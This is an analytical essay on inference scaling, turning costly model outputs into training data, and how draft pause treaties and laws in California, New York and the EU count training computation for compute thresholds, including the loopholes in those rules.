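success = a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^k]

As k grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, and the success rate approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a model is right 5 percent of the time and a checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers. If the checker also accepts 10 percent of wrong answers, the success rate cannot exceed 32 percent, however many attempts the developer pays for. The limit rises to 83 percent if the checker accepts 1 percent of wrong answers, and to 98 percent if it accepts 0.1 percent.

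Using several judges helps less than one might expect. On one mathematics test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Iyengar shows that a majority vote among judges can even lower this limit if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers.

Extra computation helps more with software and formal proofs because a computer can often check the result. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had an open DeepSeek model try to repair faults in real software. It fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 percent. By contrast, when the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*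 attributes such differences to whether an agent can check its own work.

During a pause, inference scaling would raise capabilities unevenly, with the largest gains in programming, mathematics and hacking. At least the first two are important for AI research.

### Exchanging training for inference

Early evidence on how much inference can replace training comes from a board game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Each model searched through possible moves before playing, and Jones varied how far it searched. A model trained with ten times more computation could play equally well with about 15 times less computation for search. Jones was surprised that the two were so easily exchanged, and suggested this was because search has to find a good move in only one position,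 while training has to improve play in all of them.

In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied several techniques for reducing training computation by using more at inference, in language models and other systems. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of training computation in exchange for one to two orders of magnitude more inference computation. They warned that the saving varies a lot. A later Epoch AI essay adds that the tradeoff works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

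In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord draws a simple rule from such results, counting each order of magnitude of inference compute as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute.

More recent data give a similar rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares public test results for models trained with different amounts of computation. To score 70 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

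| Source | Setting | Extra inference that replaces a tenfold increase in training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | about 15× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Several techniques | 10× to 100× |
| Ord | Rule of thumb for language models | about 27× |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Science questions | 14× by the token counts, 25× as stated |

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses fewer operations per token. The factor measured in FLOP may therefore be lower than 14.

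The rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, one trained with nine times more computation than the other. The larger model gained five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer service tasks. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which analyzes a simplified mathematical model, also concludes that extra inference beats extra training only if the scoring model is good and the task is easy enough. Inference therefore seems to be a weaker substitute for training when tasks are hard, and hard tasks are the ones that matter most for a pause.

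AISI's tests suggest that newer models make better use of large token budgets. AISI gave agents hacking tasks, measured each task's length by how long a skilled person would take, and estimated the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the best current models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this length from about 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI had earlier found that, with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, the length doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take 13 months. These were narrow tasks in which an agent can tell whether it has succeeded, so the comparison doesn't carry over to everything a model does. A developer that already uses large budgets has this gain and can't get it again during a pause.

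A small computation budget can make a model look weaker than it is. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators report results over a range of budgets. It adds that when extra computation appears not to help, the test setup may be the cause. If the parties to a pause relied on an evaluation that used little computation to decide which models were safe to keep running, they could underestimate what those models can do.

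A developer can also design a model to make many attempts at each problem. A model half the size can make twice as many attempts on the same inference budget. Roberts and colleagues fitted curves to 106 small models and found that developers planning many attempts should train a much smaller model on much more text than the usual rules recommend. They tested this with models of under a billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well it holds at the frontier. If it holds there, a developer could get more out of a capped training run by planning for repeated attempts.

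### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI gave the most striking demonstration so far of inference at scale, a proof by its agents about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

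OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. About 100 agents took 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed these on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was already public, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

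The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI has not published the size of the model. If it used a trillion parameters per token, writing 130 billion tokens took 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a quarter of a 10^24 FLOP cap on a single training run. Reading messages and documents would add to that, perhaps a great deal.

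It is hard to say how much of the result came from the computation and how much from the model. The model was new and, according to OpenAI, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The Euler result took only about 100 agents, which suggests that the model's capability mattered a lot. But OpenAI evidently thought that Navier–Stokes needed far more agents, and it shifted its resources accordingly. The remaining 170 billion tokens went to other problems, and OpenAI announced no solution to another Millennium problem that day, so a large budget was not sufficient by itself. To separate the two contributions, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to 10,000 agents running an older model and to a much smaller team running the new one, and it has published neither experiment.

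OpenAI's staff also contributed by choosing the problems, redirecting the agents and sharing ideas between groups. According to Scientific American, the idea of using an outside force to break the equations goes back to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used the same approach to solve a version of the Euler problem in August, and credit is disputed. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was released.

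The model's parameters also changed during the search. Training had begun on August 28 and was still under way, and OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version when one became available. A pause on all training from August 27 would have prevented this model from existing. If the pause had started on September 1, the search could have gone ahead with the version trained by then, but nobody can say whether it would have succeeded.

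### A cost that recurs

Inference scaling improves only the answers on which a developer uses extra computation, whereas training improves everything the model does afterwards. Inference scaling leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the next hard question takes as much computation as the last, and the model performs as before once the extra computation stops. But the results it produces, such as a proof or a better training method, remain just as useful afterwards.

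Ord compares the two costs by adding up the computation that a model uses over its lifetime. With the usual factors for training and inference, this is

C ≈ 6 × N × D + C_post + 2 × N × d × I

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, C_post the computation for post-training, d the number of answers and I the number of tokens per answer. Take a model with a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and answers of a thousand tokens. Its inference overtakes its pretraining after 30 billion answers. If every answer becomes a hundred times longer, this happens after 300 million. But someone who needs only one answer could let the model write 30 trillion tokens before the answer cost as much as the pretraining.

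If a developer with a fixed number of chips uses 100 times as much inference computation per task, it can do only 1 percent as many tasks. During a pause, it would probably reserve that much computation for its most valuable work, including AI research, unless a rule required it to devote most of its chips to outside customers.

The price of reaching a given level of capability also falls over time, by a factor of 5 to 10 each year according to Epoch AI's estimate. At a tenfold yearly decline, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. On a set of hard mathematics problems, an OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent in April 2025, and a newer one needed about 5 million that December. However, part of the price decline comes from training new models that are smaller or reason more briefly. A strict pause would slow that part, while better chips and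 software would continue to lower the price.

### Turning costly answers into training data

A developer can make the gains from inference permanent by training on the results. It runs a model on difficult problems using a lot of computation, keeps the solutions that pass a check, and trains the next model to produce them directly. Because the next model starts out more capable, it can solve still harder problems with the same amount of inference.

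DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero showed in 2017 how much such a loop can improve a system. As Ord explains, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program called on it thousands of times to look ahead. The network played much better with search than alone. After the combined system had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the outcomes of the games. The improved network then guided a new round of search. The system started with no knowledge of Go, but after 72 hours it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

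After 40 days, the system with search had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. The loop had therefore put much of the benefit of search into the parameters, where using it took no extra computation.

As an invented example of one round, suppose a language model with 100 billion parameters has a 5 percent chance of solving each of 100,000 problems on each attempt. The developer runs 60 attempts per problem, with 20,000 tokens per attempt, and obtains correct solutions to about 95,000 problems. This takes 120 billion tokens, slightly fewer than OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes, and 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Training once on one solution per solved problem takes about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than 5 percent of the total and about a thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP cap.

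DeepSeek did something similar when it made the fine-tuning data for R1, but with far fewer rounds than the hundreds behind AlphaGo Zero. Go also has fixed rules that determine who won, whereas a language model's developer needs a reliable checker for each subject. If a checker accepted wrong answers, they would enter the training data and the next model would learn them.

### Ord's argument and the replies

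Ord argued in February 2025 that inference scaling could derail AI regulation based on compute thresholds. A developer might train a model with 10^24 FLOP, below the limits in use at the time, and run it with 10,000 times more inference so that it performed like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Under inference scaling, a model's danger also depends on how someone uses it, so a training threshold alone may not separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Ord thought developers might instead use inference mainly inside the training process. Their best models could then improve rapidly through repeated rounds of this without anyone outside the company knowing.

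Caputo suggested that regulators also monitor inference computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists inference, along with fine-tuning and distillation, as a way around the law.

Ord softened this conclusion in a revised report that October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He says that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds but that governments need not abandon them. Models trained with a lot of computation also benefit from inference scaling, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. Ord also notes that no laboratory had yet visibly succeeded with the full loop for language models, which is a reason to doubt the loop's usefulness.

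Ruiloba Portilla replied to Ord in August 2026, in a project for a fellowship at MIRI, whose proposed agreement relies on compute thresholds. In every period since 2024, scores leveled off as models used more tokens, and models trained with more computation scored higher at any given budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that these results weaken Ord's example of the 10^24 FLOP model.

But Ord's example is consistent with the exchange rate. If a tenfold saving in training requires 14 to 25 times more inference, a thousandfold saving requires about 3,000 to 16,000 times more, and Ord's figure of 10,000 lies within that range. The objection has to depend on the gains leveling off, and the evidence for that is mixed. Ruiloba Portilla used mostly short science and mathematics questions and left out repeated attempts, which worked very well for Brown and colleagues. AISI used longer tasks and found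 gains continuing past 50 million tokens. Ord's thousandfold gain therefore looks implausible as a general rule, but models already achieve a smaller gain on long, checkable tasks.

Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of inference might need so many chips that only large data centers would have enough, and an agreement would monitor those anyway. But the regime he describes permits inference on existing models, so monitoring would help only if inspectors could tell what the chips were doing.

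Ruiloba Portilla considers the loop a more serious problem than the direct use of inference. The cost of running a standard set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although the estimate varies widely with the method. If the cost of generating good solutions falls that fast, developers can afford to use far more of them as training data. Public data cannot show whether any company runs the loop repeatedly, but companies clearly have the means to do so.

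The loop also matters more for a pause because it turns inference, which almost every proposal permits, into a lasting improvement. It needs some training, so a pause on post-training would interrupt it. But a developer could generate, check and store solutions during the pause, then train on all of them as soon as it ended. In a reciprocal pause, the side with more chips for inference would probably have the larger collection.

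## Rules that count computation

Whether a training project exceeds a compute threshold depends on which operations the rule counts. Pretraining the imaginary model with 100 billion parameters took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose its developer then spends months on RL and fine-tunes the model on solutions that another model wrote. A regulator could count only the pretraining, add the later training, or also add the training of the model that wrote the solutions.

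### Four ways to count

Let P be the computation for pretraining a model and F the computation for all its later training. G is the computation other models use to generate its training data, and T is the computation that went into training those other models. A rule can then limit

- pretraining only: P
- a combined total: P + F
- post-training separately: F
- a cumulative count: P + F + G + T

If a company starts from someone else's model, the cumulative count includes that model's pretraining too.

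*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gave three reasons for counting only pretraining. First, the scaling laws that link computation to performance describe pretraining. Second, fine-tuning took so little computation that including it would hardly change the total. Heim and Koessler noted one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much computation as its pretraining. Third, developers, often at other companies, fine-tune the same model many times, so someone would have to measure again after every change.

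Swift no longer looks so unusual. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 cost about 5.5 percent as much as the pretraining of its base model, and according to one second-hand estimate, Cursor itself did 85 percent of the computation behind Composer 2.5. But the practical objection still holds, because a count that includes post-training needs updating for as long as anyone trains the model.

### A draft treaty with a separate limit

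The most detailed example of such rules is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward AI far beyond human ability.

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. It lists pretraining, fine-tuning and RL, and also large searches for the best training settings and repeated rounds of self-play. A loop like AlphaGo Zero's would therefore count as one run. So might a series of small experiments, if they belong to the same search. The limits are

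- 10^24 FLOP for any training run
- 10^23 FLOP for any post-training run
- 10^22 FLOP for training without a report and prior approval

Post-training means any training after a model's pretraining, plus any training of a model that existed before the agreement. Without the second part, a company could train an old model on more bulk text, call this pretraining and claim the higher limit. Scher and colleagues also require developers to report either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that they can't lower the count by choosing a different number format.

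Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but abilities are too hard to predict. They put the general limit at about a third of the computation DeepSeek used to train V3. They expect models trained with that much computation to be safe with the methods of 2025, and they want a margin for better methods. In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI admits that this is a gamble, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would require. A training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars.

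The lower limit for post-training is aimed at models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, so an agreement can't stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications. The 10^22 threshold is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

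A limit of 10^23 FLOP still leaves room for large gains. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 took between 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, so a developer with approval could repeat it. For a model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 1 percent of the pretraining compute, and Davidson and colleagues found techniques that used less than 1 percent and produced compute-equivalent gains above 5. The limit would restrict longer RL runs like those OpenAI and xAI have carried out since R1. Those runs probably used well over 10^23 FLOP, though neither company has published a figure.

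The definitions also give developers of new models a reason to rearrange their training. RL counts as pretraining if it comes before any adaptation to particular tasks. Someone who pretrains a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then applies 2 × 10^23 of RL breaks the post-training limit. If the same RL is part of the pretraining run from the start, the total of 7 × 10^23 is legal. The notes to the draft say the lower limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, so this may be an oversight. Restricting the lower limit to those models would fix it.

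Runs between 10^22 FLOP and the limits need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the training site. The developer submits all its training code and data beforehand. Under another version of the article, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a run is normally approved if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The first version is stricter and gives each country a veto over much of the other's post-training. For a model with a trillion parameters, 10^22 FLOP is enough to fine-tune on only 1.7 billion tokens, so nearly every serious update would need approval from both countries.

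### What 16 chips can do

Scher and colleagues allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s or their equivalent, partly because a forbidden training run would take too long on a cluster that size. In the draft, they calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent of top speed. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so this equals the full 16-bit speed, or 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second for the cluster. The calculation is correct, but few developers get their chips to run that fast.

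| Computation | At full 16-bit speed | At 40 percent | At 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 18 days | 73 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 183 days | 2 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |

Ten percent is within the range that Epoch AI assumes for RL. The cluster limit protects the general threshold of 10^24 FLOP fairly well, because reaching it would take five years and hardly anyone would spend that long on one model. It protects the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP less well, because a developer fine-tuning at 40 percent of top speed can reach that limit in six months without a monitored facility.

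Memory also limits what 16 H100s can train. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so their combined 1,280 gigabytes are enough for a model with about 80 billion parameters. A developer with a larger model would have to update only some of its parameters or keep part of the data in slower memory.

### How other proposals count

Hardly any other proposal limits post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four deal mainly with verification and do not specify thresholds. The other four are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

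| Proposal | Forbids training above | Rule for post-training | Requires a license or monitoring above | Forbids clusters faster than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden above 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | No threshold | No limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | License for changes that raise capability | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
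| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | None | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The highest limit on training is a thousand times the lowest. Only Scher and colleagues give a numerical limit for post-training. Miotti and colleagues require a license for any modification that makes a model more capable. A developer can't avoid this rule by using less computation, but someone has to judge whether capability has increased.

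Limits on a cluster's speed don't depend on a definition of training, because they apply equally to rollouts, parameter updates and answers to customers. A cap of 10^19 operations per second allows about 10,000 H100s, which would take more than three years at full speed to perform 10^27 operations. Under a cap of 10^20, the same run would take 116 days. But these limits also restrict harmless services, and a company can still divide its work among several clusters.

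Any of these thresholds would need regular revision because training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical agency can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A country that had secretly found better training methods would have a good reason to withhold approval.

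### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. They do not forbid a training run because of its size. The duties start at 10^25 FLOP in European law and 10^26 in Californian law, and a reader of MIRI's post warned that officials might therefore reject a limit of 10^24. The reader thought lawmakers had based their thresholds on political feasibility rather than safety analysis. The MIRI team agreed that its post could add that analysis.

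California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count adds the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, according to the text in the legislation database AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Counsel Stack's copy of the state code has the same wording. The law doesn't mention distillation or the generation of training data.

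The rules are less clear when one company modifies another's model. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to reach the threshold. A company that fine-tunes a finished frontier model uses far less, so it could argue that it is not a frontier developer.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), one of two identical bills for an amendment to the act. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's version of the amendment has the same threshold and counting rule as California's law, almost word for word.

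The amendment also removed a clause on distillation. An earlier New York State Senate text counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if its computation cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that amount pays for 2.5 million hours, or about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s at 40 percent of top speed. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers with about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost around $3,000. The clause would not have covered that model, because the threshold was about 1,800 times higher.

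The definition of distillation had gaps too. The bill's first version, also from the New York State Senate, defined it as supervised learning that uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. That might not cover RL in which a stronger model grades the rollouts, and it would not cover training a student as large as its teacher.

Lawmakers have also considered a separate threshold for fine-tuning very large models. Under SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, a new state agency would have set that threshold, according to a State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed the bill.

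The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, an explanatory passage that Heim and Koessler quote, counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. This goes further than the American laws, though the recital doesn't mention the training of the model that generated the data. Because it refers to work that improves a model "prior to deployment", a company could argue that updates after release do not count.

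Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For the imaginary model, a third is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, 20 times the post-training limit in the MIRI draft. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 used 1 to 3 percent as many operations as the pretraining of V3, so another company could have turned V3 into R1 without becoming a provider. If the estimate for Composer 2.5 is right, Cursor used almost six times as much computation as the original training, far above the one-third threshold.

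### The methods compared

Suppose a pause uses the draft's limits of 10^24 FLOP for training and 10^23 FLOP for post-training, and consider three projects. In the first, a developer trains the imaginary model, which existed before the pause, in one RL run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. In the second, it trains the same model in 40 successive runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each. In the third, it fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers, as DeepSeek did, using 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

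| What the rule limits | One long RL run | 40 small runs | Student of R1 | Harmless work it could block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Large new models for medicine or science |
| Combined total | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on the student's own pretraining | Any repair to an existing large model |
| Each post-training run | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Very large safety runs |
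| All post-training since signing | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Repairs after the allowance runs out |
| Cumulative count | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Most small models that learn from AI-written text |

The draft would let its technical agency exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, so some of this harmless work could continue.

### One long run

A separate limit restricts the long RL run if the computation used to generate rollouts counts toward it. If the developer trains on one in ten rollouts, the updates alone use about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which the limit allows. The draft's definition of a training run includes RL, and generating rollouts is plainly part of RL, but stating explicitly that rollouts count would prevent disputes.

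A limit on the combined total also forbids the run, but only because the model's pretraining already exceeds 10^24 FLOP, so even an hour of training to correct a fault would break the rule. The parties could avoid this by starting every existing model's count at zero on the day of signing, but the rule would then be a separate limit on post-training for the models that matter most at the start of a pause.

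The separate limit leaves reasonable room for safety training. A developer can fine-tune a model with 100 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens before reaching 10^23 FLOP, and DeepSeek used only 9 to 13 billion tokens to fine-tune R1. For a model with a trillion parameters, the limit allows about 17 billion tokens, which is still enough for one round of fine-tuning the size of R1's. RL for safety takes more computation, especially when an agent has to practice long tasks, and could reach the limit much sooner.

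### Many small runs

The 40 small runs add up to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the single long run, but each is below the threshold for monitoring. On 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of top speed, each run takes about 38 minutes and the whole series takes 25 hours. Since Article IV of the draft allows runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval, a developer could run the series in a declared data center and claim to have followed the rule.

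Scher and colleagues probably didn't intend this. In their notes, they describe the thresholds as limits on the total operations used to train an AI, but Article IV limits each run, and the definitions include no rule for when two runs count as one. Inspectors could treat the series as a single process of repeated training, but the developer could reply that each run had its own data and purpose, as ordinary updates do.

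The parties could settle the matter by adding up all of a model's training since the agreement. California's law similarly includes every later modification in the total. The parties to a pause would also have to decide when a model's total should include computation used to train other models. When DeepSeek trains several specialist models and distills them into one, the final model's total should include the computation used to train all the specialists. Otherwise a developer could divide a long run among ten specialists and then combine them.

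The drawback is that repairs use up the same allowance as improvements. Suppose each model may receive 10^23 FLOP of post-training for as long as the pause lasts. A round of fine-tuning as large as R1's would take 5 to 8 percent of that for a model with 100 billion parameters, and 54 to 78 percent for one with a trillion. A developer that used up its allowance on programming skills in the first month could not repair a dangerous fault in the sixth. A reserve for safety training would help, although safety and capability training are hard to tell apart. Renewing the allowance every year would be simpler, but it would let models improve slowly throughout the pause.

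### A small student of a large teacher

Rules that leave out the teacher model's computation do not catch distillation. Distilling a student model from R1 took 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below both the monitoring threshold and the higher limits on computation.

A rule could also count the computation the teacher uses to write its answers, though this may not be enough. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) gives a formula for this and uses a teacher of 70 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. At the usual 2 operations per parameter for generation and 6 for training, the teacher needs 1.4 × 10^11 operations to write each token, and the student needs 4.8 × 10^10 to train on it. Generation is then 74 percent of the total, so including it almost quadruples the count.

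Counting the computation used to write the training examples makes little difference for R1's student, because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token and the student trained on every example two or three times. If a model of R1's size wrote all 800,000 examples, writing them took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which raises the total from 2 × 10^21 to 2.3 × 10^21. Even if the developer threw away three answers for each one it kept, the total would be about 3.3 × 10^21.

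The computation used to generate data can also be counted in different ways. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes small models trained entirely on synthetic data, is unusually open about the computation it used. Producing the final dataset took 6,145 H100-hours, or about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP if the chips ran at 20 percent of top speed. The paper divides this among the four models trained on the data, giving 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP each. But the whole project, including experiments, took 16,044 chip-hours. At the same speed, that is 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is ten times the per-model figure and enough to require monitoring under the MIRI draft.

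Under a cap, each model's count should include all the computation used to build its dataset. Dividing that computation among several models is sensible in a budget, but here it would let a developer lower the count for its best model by training three more on the same data. The project's chip-hours leave out its calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied training examples for some of the tools that built the dataset. Customers generally can't find out how much computation such a call uses.

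The count reaches the limit only if it includes the teacher's training. V3's pretraining and R1's post-training together took about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the general threshold. But this rule would also forbid a hospital from training a tiny model for sorting letters if a chatbot had written a few hundred of the examples. Much of the text on the internet now comes from language models, so almost any new dataset would include text from a model trained above the threshold. The parties could ignore AI-written text below some share of the data, but s1 improved greatly with only 1,000 examples from Gemini.

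SB 53 provides useful criteria for judging such a rule. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law covers them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A full cumulative count does badly on all three criteria, because a developer often doesn't know which models wrote its data, and the makers of those models rarely publish how much computation they used. If a pause is meant to stop distillation, it would be better to forbid training on a stronger model's outputs directly.

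## Rules on research, methods and capabilities

Several proposals regulate AI development more directly than limits on training computation do. They restrict what researchers may study, how companies may use their chips, which models may help with AI research, or how capable or dangerous a model may become. For example, a ban on training with a stronger model's outputs would apply no matter how little computation the training used.

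### A treaty ban on research

A compute limit restricts less each year as methods improve, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues adds a research ban. Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation needed
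- ways of training such systems outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty's technical agency sorts this research into two categories. Controlled research may continue, but the national government must monitor it and let the division review it. Prohibited research must stop, and no country may support it by funding, teaching or publishing it. A company can't avoid the ban by hiring an employee in a second country who operates chips in a third, because each country is responsible for its part. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, remains legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

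Training runs that need approval would also have to use approved methods, such as those on a list. Inspectors would treat a new method in such a run as evidence of restricted research. This makes secret research less useful, since a developer that discovers a better optimizer can't use it in a monitored run without revealing the research. The developer could still use the optimizer in runs too small to need approval, or save it until the treaty ends.

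Algorithmic research is the ban's main target, and even the smallest experiment can fall under it. Post-training may continue within the compute limits if it uses old methods. Distillation is an old method, so it would presumably be permitted, and a follower could keep copying a leader's abilities.

It is less clear how the ban applies to data, which Patel and Han consider the main source of recent progress in pretraining. Article VIII restricts better training methods, but a developer could argue that a cleaner dataset or a new set of programming tasks is not a method.

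The draft treats using inference scaling differently from researching it. Its definition of training excludes writing a better prompt or letting a model reason for longer. But Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the research ban should cover advances in inference algorithms. A company could therefore run 10,000 agents on a problem, but might break the treaty by inventing a better way to coordinate them.

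The treaty has few other controls on inference because models did not seem capable enough in August 2025 to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues add that once AI can substantially automate its own development, an agreement has to control inference as well as training. If METR is right about how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, a treaty signed today would probably need inference controls.

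### Objections to the ban

Scher and colleagues defend forbidding research in this case, though they agree with most people that it is normally a bad idea. They argue that more efficient training would weaken limits on compute. If training became three times as efficient each year, even home computers would eventually need monitoring. Steady progress would give some warning, but a single invention might not. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach outside deep learning might need so little computation that compute limits would not restrict it.

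They also cite precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to run certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Neither case is very close to AI. Nobody knows whether the nuclear rule is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could decide. At Asilomar, the scientists restricted their own work, whereas thousands of AI researchers in competing companies already know much of what Article VIII would restrict.

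Governments could also abuse the power to monitor researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they expect power to be far more concentrated without a treaty, because perhaps one to ten people might control a superintelligence. Readers will find that comparison persuasive only if they think superintelligence is likely soon.

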